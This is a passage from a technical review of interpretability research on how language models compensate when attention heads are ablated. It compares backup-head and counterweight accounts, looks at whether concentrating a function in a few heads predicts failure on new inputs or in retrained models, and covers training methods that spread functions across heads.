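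Finally, Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups' response helps the model. They removed the name movers while holding the eight backups at their original outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Part of the model's recovery therefore depends on the backups changing their outputs.

### Weaker evidence from other models

Only GPT-2 small has a documented list of backup heads, so tests on other models are less direct. Gong and colleagues studied the copying of repeated text in eight models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. In each model, they removed the four strongest induction heads together with the ten heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest. This did more damage than removing the same four with ten random heads, by a factor that ranged from 1.9 in Pythia-160M to 22.5 in Qwen2.5-7B and averaged 6.7 across model families.

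However, a gradient score from the intact models averaged 6.9. If scores from intact models find heads that are equally damaging to remove, those heads may be ones the model already uses for copying rather than dormant backups. The experiment shows that the method finds important heads in larger models, but it provides little evidence that dormant backups are common there.

A test in GPT-2 small covered twelve cases (four primary sets, each with three forms of prompt) and compared every head's score with the repair lost when that head could not react. The correlation was positive in eleven cases but averaged only 0.12. It was 0.20 for name movers and 0.03 for heads that detect repeated words, so the score does little to predict which heads carry the repair outside the name-mover circuit.

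### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues varied the damage gradually because ablation shows only two states, before and after removal. A component that switches on at some threshold and one that responds in proportion to the damage can look the same at those two points.

They used pairs of statements that differ in one fact, so that one is true and the other false. Suppose that a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint $m$ is 4. If $a$ is the activation on the statement being tested, $a'$ the activation on its partner, and $v$ the value that the experimenter imposes, then the dose is

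$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

For the true statement, leaving the neuron at 6 gives a dose of +1. Setting it to 4 gives 0, which removes the information about which statement the model is reading. Setting it to 2 gives −1, the signal for the opposite statement.

Zeroing the neuron gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, well past the opposite signal, and +2 on the false statement, which doubles the original signal. The same ablation would then weaken the neuron's signal in one case and strengthen it in the other. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the data contain equal numbers of true and false statements, but it can still give a large dose on any single pair. In the experiments, the dose reached 5.1 in magnitude.

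### Components that already push back

The task was to judge whether a statement was true or false, in four instruction-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carried 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the core's dose and measured how much each later component $r$ helped the right verdict. Their law is a straight line:

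$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The term $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes independently of the core, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the core. Components with a negative $\gamma_r$ are counterweights, which contribute more as the core's signal falls, while those with a positive $\gamma_r$ are relays, which pass the signal on.

A neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B illustrates the law. On true statements, $\text{own}_r$ is −0.404 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.399.

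| Dose of the core | State of the core | Predicted contribution of the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Normal | −0.404 − 0.399 = −0.803 |
| 0 | Midway between the two statements | −0.404 |
| −1 | As on the opposite statement | −0.404 + 0.399 = −0.005 |

In the intact model, with the core at its normal dose, the neuron lowers the margin in favour of the right verdict by 0.77. This effect halves when the core is made neutral and disappears when the core is reversed, where the measured value is +0.02. An experimenter who saw only the change would credit the neuron with a repair of about 0.8, although it had never performed the core's function.

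Of 81 components that could receive the core's signal, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This is strong evidence that many later components respond to the core, but the test did not check whether the response was linear. The evidence for linearity comes from intermediate doses held back from the fit, where the line's predictions were typically off by no more than 9% of each component's full range. A curve fitted the same points better, so the linear law is a good approximation but not exact. Beyond a full reversal, responses levelled off and the line no longer fit.

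The scope is also narrow. All the main results come from one task, with the answer read at a single token. Of the 68 components, 49 are individual neurons and only 18 are parts of attention heads. Ahmad and colleagues chose candidates whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "wrong", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for the rest of the network.

### The same circuit measured both ways

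The name-mover circuit, whose heads other researchers had chosen, is a more relevant test of the law. Ahmad and colleagues varied the outputs of two of the three name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, between their values on a sentence and on the same sentence with the two names swapped. Of the circuit's ten heads in later layers, seven followed the law, all as counterweights. The negative name mover L10H7 had the steepest slope, −0.886, and the next steepest was −0.127. The other negative name mover's response was curved, but became straight when the experimenters also controlled L10H7.

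They conclude that the backups reported in this circuit are the release of a coupling that was already active. But they define a counterweight only by its slope, so the definition can include heads that most people would call backups. For example, a head with $\text{own}_r = 0.2$ and $\gamma_r = -0.1$ supports the right name by 0.1 normally and by 0.2 when the name movers are neutral. It counts as a counterweight even though it never suppresses the answer and supplies more of the missing information after the damage.

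The dispute therefore combines two separate questions. The first is whether a component supplies the missing information or merely stops suppressing it. The second is whether it responds in proportion to the damage or switches on. A linear relationship between damage and response helps to answer only the second question.

The direct contributions that Gong and colleagues measured are more informative for the first question. Each one is the total amount that a group of heads pushes the model towards the right name.

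| Heads | Intact model | After removing the name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

Both kinds of compensation seem to contribute roughly equally. The backup heads already had a positive effect on the right name, and that effect tripled after the ablation, so they do take over some of the lost function. The combined effect of the other heads went from negative to slightly positive. These include the two negative name movers, which suppress the right name less after the ablation. However, the figures do not separate individual heads, and some of the change may come from normalisation. Normalisation does not explain the growth in the backups' effect, about 80% of which remained when the experimenters held the normalisation scale fixed.

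Each method is poorly suited to finding the compensation that the other detects. For example, the effect of the Mistral neuron in the table above shrinks from −0.80 to −0.40 when the core becomes neutral. Conditional co-ablation is designed to find effects that grow, so it would give this neuron a negative score and rank it below components that do nothing.

The dose method can also miss backup heads, and L10H6 may be an example. Its direct contribution tripled when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, but Ahmad and colleagues found a slope of only −0.012, too small to distinguish from zero. The third name mover, which they left intact, is unlikely to explain this result because it is in the same layer as L10H6, so L10H6 cannot read its output.

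The difference between removal and exchange is a more promising explanation. Exchanging the names changes which name the name movers copy, but they still copy one. If L10H6 responds to whether an earlier head has copied any name, removal would activate it and an exchange would not. That would fit Rushing and Nanda's evidence that backups stay mostly inactive when an earlier head has already responded. The explanation needs testing, because one group also measured a direct contribution while the other measured a total effect.

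A single neuron's activation is one number, so zero always lies somewhere on its dose scale. A head's output in GPT-2 small has 64 numbers, and the zero vector will not usually lie on the line between its outputs on two sentences. Removing a head by setting its output to zero can therefore have an effect that no dose on that line reproduces. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out a component that is almost unconnected to the core in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation.

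### A search that found no backup

Some functions may have no effective backup. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models choose between a word for a person and a word for a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word such as "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a word such as "storm". They tested GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and measured the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus that of several hundred nouns for things.

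They ranked the connections between components, not the components themselves. The smallest circuits that reproduced at least 85% of the preference contained about 2% to 13% of each model's connections. Disabling just the 20 most important connections reduced the preference to less than a tenth of its normal strength. Of the other groups of 20 they tried, the most damaging left 58% to 74% of the preference.

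Punzo and colleagues looked for a backup by deleting the whole circuit and searching the remaining connections for another one. The best they found reproduced less than 0.05% of the preference. When they deleted only the top 20 connections, the best remaining circuit reproduced 2 to 6%. Each model had kept almost exactly that much when they disabled the 20 connections and left everything else in place, so the second search mostly confirms the earlier result.

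The finding is evidence against a compact backup, but not against every kind of redundancy. Punzo and colleagues note that a backup might appear with a different measure or dataset, or might be spread over a much larger set of connections. They also searched using only the sentences that the models had handled correctly, about half of the total.

This is also hard to treat as evidence about backup heads because the circuits consisted mostly of MLP blocks, and attention heads had a much smaller role. One of the most important connections carried the input into the first MLP block. If that connection were removed, a backup that needed the same information from that block would fail along with the original circuit.

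Deleting a connection also replaced its signal with the one from the partner sentence, so the model received evidence for "flooded" instead of "inspected". A backup that responds to a missing signal might therefore never have become active. The same problem arose with L10H6, and the search would have been more informative if it had also used mean ablation.

### Partial and repeated damage

Reduced suppression and real backups should protect a model in different ways as more heads are removed. Suppose three heads support an answer in each of two models. In the first, each head adds 1.0 to the logit difference, and a counterweight subtracts 0.6 for every 1.0 added. In the second, each head adds 0.4, and two backups can each replace one lost head.

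| Important heads removed | Logit difference with a counterweight | Logit difference with two backups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

With the counterweight, each removal has an effect of 0.4 instead of 1.0, but nothing remains once all three heads are gone. With the backups, early removals have no effect, but once the backups are exhausted, each further removal has its full effect. In this case, someone who tested only the first removal would overestimate how much more damage the model could take.

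The name-mover circuit looks more like the backup model. Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by 11%, and removing the eight backups as well brought the total reduction to 51%.

But its response to partial damage is gradual. Gong and colleagues turned down the name movers in four equal steps and measured how much removing one backup hurt performance, on average, at each stage. The average rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These increases are nearly equal, as the law of Ahmad and colleagues predicts for a fixed slope, which is evidence against the backups all switching on at the same threshold. Switching is still possible, because the average could rise smoothly if different heads switched on at different points, or if the same head did so at different points on different prompts.

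The two accounts are therefore compatible for this circuit. The backup heads supply the missing name, on average roughly in proportion to the damage.

The evidence from disturbing more than one neuron in the true-or-false task is less consistent. Three of the four models had two core neurons, and disturbing both produced more compensation than disturbing either alone. In Mistral-7B, moderately disturbing both produced more compensation than the sum of the two separate responses, so testing the neurons one at a time would have underestimated it. In Gemma-2-9B, reversing both produced slightly less than the sum.

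### An experiment to separate the accounts

Neither group increased the important signal above its normal level. Doing so would be a good test of whether later heads act as a standing counterweight or a dormant backup. If they already oppose the name movers in proportion to their output, making the name movers 50% stronger should increase that opposition. If they are a backup, they are already almost inactive at the normal level, so their contribution should stay flat. A plot of their contribution against name-mover strength would therefore continue in a line through the normal level in the first case and bend there in the second.

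The experiment should separately vary how strongly the name movers copy and which name they copy. If the explanation for L10H6 is right, its contribution should rise as the copying weakens and stay the same when only the name changes. The contribution of a head that responds to the name itself would change in both cases. Results should be reported for individual heads and prompts, since an average can hide a switch.

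A second step would measure how much each kind of compensation contributes. After removing the name movers, experimenters could hold the backups at their original outputs, then the negative name movers, then both, with the normalisation scale fixed throughout. Gong and colleagues have done this only for the backups, and they let the normalisation scale vary. If holding the backups caused most of the further drop in performance, the circuit would have real redundancy. If holding the negative name movers caused most of it, much of the apparent redundancy would come from reduced suppression, and the model would be closer to failure than its performance after the first ablation suggests.

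## Whether concentration predicts failure on new inputs or in retrained models

A model keeps all its heads in ordinary use, but its inputs change and developers train new versions. Concentration is a practical risk only if these changes cause functions concentrated in a few heads to fail more often than functions spread across many.

Concentration does not necessarily predict failure on new inputs. Suppose that a head processes 10% of some unfamiliar kind of input incorrectly, and that one function relies on this head alone while another uses three such heads.

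| How the function uses its heads | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| One head | 10% |
| Three heads with independent errors, majority decides | 2.8% |
| Three heads that misread the same inputs | 10% |
| Three heads with independent errors, all of them needed | 27.1% |

Spreading a function over more heads can make it more or less reliable, depending on whether the heads' errors coincide and how later components combine their outputs, neither of which is captured by a measure of concentration.

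### Heads that link an ambiguous word to its context

The most detailed evidence on how particular heads cope with changed inputs comes from a study of words with several meanings, *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025). It examined how Pythia models use a cue word to interpret the ambiguous word after it, as when "marinated" indicates that "lamb" is meat and "friendly" that it is an animal. For each of 504 sentence pairs, Rivière and Trott measured the distance between a model's two vectors for the ambiguous word. They then checked how well these distances predicted human ratings of how closely related the two uses were. The distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for the 14-million-parameter model and 52% for the 410-million-parameter one. The corresponding figure for human raters was 64%.

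To find the heads involved, they measured how strongly each head attended from the ambiguous word to the cue at many points during training, and looked for heads whose attention to the cue rose as the model's performance improved. In the 14M model, which has 24 heads, two heads in the third layer stood out. At the end of training, one of them (head 2) gave the cue 76% of its attention on average. The 410M model has 384 heads and many more candidates.

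In all these sentences the cue comes directly before the ambiguous word, so a head that always attends to the preceding word would look like a specialist. Rivière and Trott therefore compared attention to the cue with attention to preceding words in general. They also inserted a phrase between the cue and the ambiguous word, as in "friendly sort of lamb", and changed the cue's part of speech, as in "He swung the bat".

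| Test | 14M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| More attention to the cue than to preceding words in general | Only head 2 at the end of training | 11 heads |
| Cue moved further away | Head 1 still attended to it, but head 2 attended mainly to the last inserted word | Several heads still attended to it |
| Cue is a verb or a noun | Almost entirely different heads for verbs and nouns | A few heads attended to both |

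Finally, they disabled the heads by setting their query and key matrices to zero, so that their attention no longer depended on the words. In the 14M model, this removed about a fifth more of the original performance than disabling other heads in the same layer. When they disabled heads in the 410M model that had done well across the tests, the extra loss was about 30 times smaller in absolute terms, and it disappeared in the layer whose vectors best matched the human ratings.

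The 14M model therefore depended more on its few heads than the 410M model did, and those heads were less robust to changed sentences. The weak-point view predicts this pattern, but two models are not enough to establish it. The pattern might also arise because one head is a much larger share of the 14M model, or because the 410M model was far better at the task to begin with.

The tests on changed sentences measured only attention. Rivière and Trott had no human ratings for these sentences, so they could not check whether either model interpreted them worse. They also did not repeat the ablations on the changed sentences. Head 1 may still supply the cue when head 2 stops attending to it.

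A head's attention pattern can also be a poor guide to whether the model depends on it. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) describes heads in an early version of OLMo 1B that hardly attended to the first token, though they later did. Ablating them already lowered accuracy much more than ablating matched controls. In an early version of a Pythia model, by contrast, some heads attended to the previous token but did not yet contribute to the function associated with that pattern.

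### Heads that amplify damage and heads that limit it

*Input Perturbations Propagate Differently*, a blog post by emilyzfliu, combines changed inputs with ablation. emilyzfliu corrupted 128-token Wikipedia passages by replacing tokens, replacing characters, or shuffling the tokens within a stretch of text. For each kind of corruption, emilyzfliu selected the heads in GPT-2 small whose attention became most concentrated or most diffuse as the corruption increased, then ablated each of these heads separately to test whether the model's output moved closer to its output on the clean text.

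With corrupted characters, ablating L11H11 or L11H7 brought the output closer to the original, which suggests that these heads were passing on the effects of the corruption. With shuffled tokens, ablating most of the selected heads made the output worse, so they seemed to be compensating for the shuffling. With replaced tokens, none of the selected heads had a clear effect when ablated.

emilyzfliu acknowledges that this evidence is tentative. The post tests only a few heads in one small model, and it counts a head as harmful or helpful if ablating it changes the output gap by more than 0.15%. It also does not compare these heads with randomly chosen ones. If the result holds up, a head's importance on clean text would be a poor guide to its role on corrupted text, because a model might do better on some inputs without a head it normally uses.

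### The missing test

A direct test would measure both head concentration and performance under distribution shift (a systematic change in the inputs) in the same set of models, but no published study appears to have done this. The closest studies examine whether a model uses the same components on different inputs. This is separate from concentration, because a model could use the same single head for every input or the same fifty.

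In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) estimated how much each connection in a model mattered for a task, then compared the rankings between variants of the task. For addition, the variants differed in how many digits each number had, from one to eight. A model that had learned that order does not affect a sum should add a long number and a short one the same way in either order. Gemma-2-2B used noticeably different connections for the two orders, and its accuracy sometimes differed between them by more than 20 percentage points.

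The same mismatch appeared in phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on logical expressions. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value does not change the answer, but the model used different connections when parentheses were present, and its performance fell by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer. The model used different connections for these too, but its performance stayed stable. Sun therefore argues that how consistent a model's connections should be depends on the task. The evidence is a correlation within a few models, and the connections include MLP blocks as well as heads.

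*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, of 48 image classifiers. Each classifier scored higher if its circuit for each class of object stayed similar across visual styles and differed from its circuits for other classes. The classifiers' ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking by accuracy on unfamiliar styles. However, only one of the four architectures has attention heads, and the score measures similarity between circuits, not how few components they contain.

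*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) examines whether the ability to handle longer inputs transfers between related tasks. As transfer improved during training, ablating each head had more similar effects on the two tasks. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three prompt formats for the same reasoning steps in two models with about 8 billion parameters. For most roles that involve reading facts and rules, a few top heads stayed the same across formats while lower-ranked heads changed. As the lists of top heads grew longer, their overlap across formats fell to roughly 40–70%. A short list of important heads may therefore carry over to a new format better than a long one, but all three formats used the same sequence of steps.

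The ten training runs of Pythia-160m mentioned earlier needed between one and five heads for indirect object identification. Testing them on sentences that also repeat the correct name would show directly whether the more concentrated runs fail more often. Ten runs could reveal only a strong relationship, but because they share the same model size and training data, the comparison would have far fewer confounders than one between different models.

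### Matching heads between training runs

A model retrained from new random starting values may be just as capable but use other heads. Heads within a layer have no natural order, because swapping two of them together with their weights leaves the model's output unchanged. Head 5 in one run therefore has no special relationship to head 5 in another, and researchers have to match heads by what they do.

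*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, matches them by their attention patterns. Write $A_i^m(p)$ for the table of attention weights that head $i$ in run $m$ produces on prompt $p$. The stability of the head is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_j\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\bigl(A_i^m(p),\,A_j^n(p)\bigr)$$

The cosine measures how similar two tables are, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical proportions. The researchers averaged it over 100 prompts and found the most similar head $j$ in the same layer of each of the other runs. They trained 26 kinds of model with 2 to 12 layers. Most had 50 runs, but the largest, GPT-2 small with 124 million parameters, had five runs for each of two training methods.

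Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth. Allowing matches in any layer raised the scores only slightly, so the unstable heads had not simply moved to other layers.

The study found some clues to why the middle layers differ, but did not establish the cause. Heads in these layers were the least similar to other heads in the same layer, and longer prompts reduced their stability further. Layers with larger query weights also tended to be less stable. In models with at least four layers, the correlation between weight size and stability was always negative, but it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96 and was calculated from only 4 to 12 layers per model.

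The matching method may explain part of the dip. Several heads can share the same best match, so a head with a common attention pattern, such as attending to the first token, is more likely to have a close match in another run than a head with a distinctive pattern. Two heads could also have similar patterns but write different information into the residual stream, or perform the same function with different patterns.

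### Are the unstable heads important?

A head's instability between runs matters little if the head is unimportant, so the researchers zeroed each head and measured the rise in perplexity. Within the later layers, zeroing an unstable head tended to raise perplexity more than zeroing a more stable head in the same layer, and this tendency grew with depth.

The evidence for this is weak. The study describes the correlations within layers as small and somewhat noisy, and its summary for general readers limits the claim to "some deeper layers". With only eight heads in a layer, a correlation must reach a magnitude of about 0.7 before chance is an unlikely explanation. The study also compares heads only with others in the same layer, so it does not show that unstable heads are the most important ones in the whole model.

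Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, had a clearer effect. The researchers trained matching sets of models with Adam, a standard optimiser, and with AdamW, a version that adds weight decay. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models, with almost no change in perplexity. Its effect was small in the shallower models that had MLP blocks. Developers can therefore make internal structure more repeatable without an obvious loss of quality, at least in small models. The researchers did not measure whether weight decay also changes how concentrated the important functions are.

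In other small models too, a function can develop in different heads in different training runs. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 51-million-parameter model six times to recall a code word from earlier in a text. All six runs learned the task, each with different heads. In one run, ablating four heads in the first layer lowered accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while ablating four others in that layer had no effect. Rivière and Trott examined nine runs of Pythia-14M. The head that attended most to the cue was in the third layer in about half of the runs and in the fourth layer in the rest, but it developed at nearly the same point in training in every run.

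### Changes during further training

The important heads can also change during a single training run. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks the heads that help Pythia models match a verb to a singular or plural subject. In Pythia-1b, L15H7 and L15H2 accounted for almost all of this function early in training. By step 18,000, L13H7 had become the most important head, and remained so until the end. None of the models examined had the same three most important heads at step 2,000 and step 143,000. The function stayed concentrated in a few heads, but which heads performed it changed, often after the model's behaviour had stabilised.

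Whether the important heads in a finished model stay the same after further training seems to depend on the type of training. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the heads most important for English-to-Chinese translation in LLaMA-2-7B shifted considerably after further pretraining on a billion tokens, but changed little after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example translations. Wu and colleagues likewise found that retrieval heads mostly keep their role after fine-tuning.

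Only one study comes close to linking concentration with what a model loses in retraining. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Supervised fine-tuning concentrated the new task in a small group of heads, while reinforcement learning spread the changes more evenly. At peak performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had preserved 15.8 percentage points more of the original circuit. But the training method could have caused both the concentration and the loss. Neither method changed the original model's most important heads more than others, which is evidence against the idea that importance itself makes a head more likely to be overwritten.

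Further training can also repair damage that looks serious at first. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) tests replacing the attention of 36 heads with fixed patterns. Perplexity immediately rose by 4.1% with one method of choosing the heads and by 5.1% with another. After another 2,500 training updates, the increases had shrunk to 0.79% and 0.67%, so the method that was initially worse ended up slightly better. Both methods were designed to select heads that seemed safe to replace, so a model might not recover as well from losing its most important ones. Even so, the immediate increase in perplexity after an ablation does not reliably predict the increase that remains after retraining.

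### Monitors and edits tied to a named head

Suppose a developer monitors one retrieval head to check whether a model's answers come from the document it received. If the developer later trains a replacement from scratch, the monitor will read the head at the same position, which may have a different function. The monitor will still produce numbers, so the failure may go unnoticed. Similarly, an edit that zeroes a specific head could leave the unwanted behaviour intact in the new model and damage something unrelated.

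The developer would need to find the head again after training from scratch, and probably after substantial further pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning seems less disruptive, but a quick check afterward would still be sensible and should include an ablation, because a head with the right attention pattern may not have the expected function. If unstable heads are more important in deeper layers, the heads most worth monitoring there may also be the hardest to find again.

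*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* reports that the residual stream is more similar between runs than the heads are, but a monitor that reads one particular direction in the residual stream would still need retraining for each new run. The study measures this similarity with centred kernel alignment, which compares how two runs arrange a set of prompts relative to one another and ignores rotations of the whole arrangement. Two runs can therefore score highly even if they represent the same fact along different directions. The study scores heads with a different formula, so the size of the gap between heads and residual stream is hard to interpret.

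A monitor can fail on new inputs even when the model has not changed. A monitor that used head 2 of Pythia-14M to identify the cue would work for "friendly lamb", but would mainly pick out "of" in "friendly sort of lamb". Developers should test monitors on changed inputs as well as on new versions of the model.

### What is known about scale

It is unclear whether importance is more concentrated in larger models. Bair and colleagues conclude that it is, at least for some abilities, but the maths results discussed earlier do not clearly support this. Rivière and Trott found that the larger of their two models depended less on individual heads. These findings come from different tasks and model sizes, so they do not directly contradict each other.

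Measuring concentration as a share of all heads can make it appear to depend on model size. Xu found a circuit of three to six induction heads that was necessary in every model tested, from 51 million parameters to 7 billion. A five-head circuit is 3.5% of a model with 144 heads but only 0.5% of one with 1,024, even if it works the same way in both. Comparing models by parameter count does not correct for this, because models of different sizes can have the same number of heads. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-3B, both tested by Bair and colleagues, each have 512.

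Models from different families also differ in training data and design, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Xu measured the share of heads that attended to the induction target more than expected by chance.

| Model | Share of heads above chance |
|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 18.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 18.5% |
| Pythia-1B | 25.8% |
| OLMo 1B | 4.7% |
| OLMoE, which uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time | 27.3% |

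The share was nearly the same in the two smallest Pythia models, but Pythia-1B had more than five times the share of OLMo 1B, a model of similar size. Xu found that among the three largest models, the share varied with how strongly the heads favoured the first token, not with model size.

The design of the MLP blocks can also affect concentration. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) describes small transformers that learned to add seven to a number. With ordinary MLP blocks, the leading head supplied about 29% of the heads' contribution to the digits affected by carrying, close to an even split. Its share was 57% with narrower blocks and 63% with a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of the available blocks. These figures measure contribution rather than the damage from ablation, but they show that concentration can double without adding heads.

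Even studies that stay within one design can have this problem. In the head-stability study, the gap between the most and least stable layers widened in deeper models, but the 12-layer models were also trained on a different and larger dataset. The Pythia models all use the same data, although their depth, width and number of heads still change with size. Researchers would also need several runs at each size, because runs of the same model can differ in concentration, as those of Pythia-160m do. Comparing one small model with one large model therefore cannot separate the effect of size from chance.

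## Training models to spread a function across more heads

If concentration makes a model fragile, training it to spread a function over more heads should make it more robust. A direct test would be to train models that differ only in how widely they spread a function, then compare how often they fail. Researchers have come closest to this by removing heads at random during training and by changing the training text.

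### Dropping whole heads

Ordinary dropout randomly disables individual values inside a network during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. *Scheduled DropHead* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2020) disables whole attention heads instead. Pruning experiments in 2019 had shown that translation models could lose many heads with little damage, and Zhou and colleagues wanted the heads that contributed little to contribute more.

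At each training step, every head in a layer has a small chance of being dropped. Write $\xi_h = 0$ for a dropped head and $\xi_h = 1$ for one that stays. With $H$ heads in the layer, the attention output becomes

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{h} \xi_h\, h(x), \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\xi_h$$

Here $\gamma$ is the share of heads that remain. Dividing by it keeps the output at roughly the size it will have after training, when all the heads are present. (The paper's formula draws each $\xi_h$ with the dropout rate as the probability of a one, which would drop most heads at a low rate, but the text makes the intended meaning clear.)

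Suppose four heads in one layer contribute 4, 2, 1 and 1 to one number in the residual stream, for a total of 8. In a second layer, four heads contribute 2 each. The table shows the effect of dropping one head, which makes $\gamma$ equal to 0.75.

| Head dropped | Uneven layer: remaining sum | Uneven layer: rescaled | Even layer: remaining sum | Even layer: rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 5.33 | 6 | 8 |
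| Second | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Third | 7 | 9.33 | 6 | 8 |
| Fourth | 7 | 9.33 | 6 | 8 |

The rescaled outputs average 8 in both layers, but the uneven layer's output ranges from 5.33 to 9.33 depending on which head is missing. Later layers handle a steady input more easily, so training can reduce the model's errors by evening out the contributions. Real heads write vectors rather than single numbers, so even when their contributions are equal in size, the remaining heads must supply the information that the missing head would have provided.

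The dropout rate follows a V-shaped schedule. In the translation experiments it started at 0.2, so a layer with 16 heads initially lost about three on average. It fell steadily to zero during warm-up, the opening phase in which training updates grow to full size, then climbed back over the remaining steps. Zhou and colleagues wanted the high initial rate to stop a few heads from dominating early, and the high final rate to limit overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that do not carry over to new data.

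The DropHead paper cites Michel and colleagues as evidence that a few heads become dominant at the very start of training. But when Michel and colleagues pruned a model after its first or second pass through the data, most heads still seemed to matter about equally. The comparison of schedules doesn't clearly support this explanation either. On English-to-German translation, the V-shaped schedule reached 29.4 BLEU, a constant drop rate 29.2, and a rate that only rose 29.0. A rate that only fell reached 28.7, the same as training without DropHead.

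The overall gain with DropHead was 0.7 BLEU. It was larger in a model with 32 smaller heads per layer instead of 16, where the score rose from 28.4 to 29.6. But Zhou and colleagues lowered the ordinary dropout rate in the MLP blocks from 0.3 to 0.2 when they added DropHead, so some of the gain could come from that change. On seven text-classification datasets, DropHead raised the accuracy of a small model trained from scratch by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points. The gains were mostly smaller for BERT, perhaps because its dominant heads had formed before DropHead began.

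Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the trained translation models depended less on individual heads. They removed the most important head from each layer in turn and averaged the drop in BLEU. With DropHead, the average drop shrank from 0.47 to 0.28 for encoder self-attention, from 1.05 to 0.70 for encoder-decoder attention, and from 0.32 to 0.25 for decoder self-attention. Models trained with DropHead also kept more of their performance when many heads were pruned.

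This is good evidence that training can make a model more tolerant of missing heads, but weaker evidence that it spreads functions more evenly across heads. DropHead removes heads during training, whereas an ordinary model is trained with all of them present. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a reduction in what Li and Janson call spoofing, the damage caused by unfamiliar internal states. Zhou and colleagues also did not test the models on misspelled or unfamiliar text, so their results apply to robustness to lost components, not to changed inputs.

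### Adding practice at copying

Another approach keeps all the heads and changes the training data. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested whether extra training on copying would give a model more useful induction heads. Their method, Bi-Induct, mixes snippets of random tokens into ordinary training text. Each snippet contains 20 tokens, a separator, and the same 20 tokens again. One variation reverses the second set of tokens, and another chooses forward or reverse order with equal probability.

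At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the natural passages on average, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and compared them with models trained only on natural text. Models of the same size had the same number of training updates, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

Sabry and Belz tested how much the models depended on induction by removing the strongest induction heads and running the models on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing the first item in a list, with ten worked examples in each prompt. They describe the removed heads as the top 2% in each layer, but no layer had more than 24 heads and at least one was always removed, so this meant exactly one head per layer. That is about 8% of all heads in the smallest model and 4% in the largest. The table shows the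 percentage change in average score relative to the intact model.

| Training text | 0.13B: induction heads | 0.13B: random heads | 0.5B: induction heads | 0.5B: random heads | 1B: induction heads | 1B: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | −22.6 | +17.0 | −14.6 | −4.2 | −19.5 | −4.0 |
| With repeated snippets | −4.9 | +7.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 | −14.5 | −2.6 |
| With reversed snippets | −5.3 | +5.3 | −8.3 | −1.2 | −12.9 | +0.7 |
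| With both | −19.2 | 0.0 | −12.5 | 0.0 | −8.7 | −4.0 |

At every size, removing induction heads hurt the natural-text model most. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text produces more centralised induction circuits, while the snippets tend to produce more distributed and redundant activity.

The results of removing random heads make this conclusion less certain. In the 0.5B model trained on natural text, removing induction heads did 10.4 percentage points more damage than removing random heads. The difference was 14.1 points in the 0.5B model trained with repeated snippets, so by this measure the natural-text model was no longer the most dependent on induction heads. The results for the smallest models are also hard to interpret. The natural-text model scored only 5.3% before any heads were removed, so its 17% improvement after losing random heads was a gain of less than one percentage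 point.

Measurements of the heads' attention are similarly mixed. Sabry and Belz took the strongest induction head in each layer and counted how many of these heads showed any copying activity. They compared the natural-text model with the best-performing snippet model at each size. The snippet model had more active heads at 0.13B (five against three) and 0.5B (eight against seven), but the natural-text model had more at 1B (twelve against six). The largest natural-text model depended more on these heads even though more of them were active.

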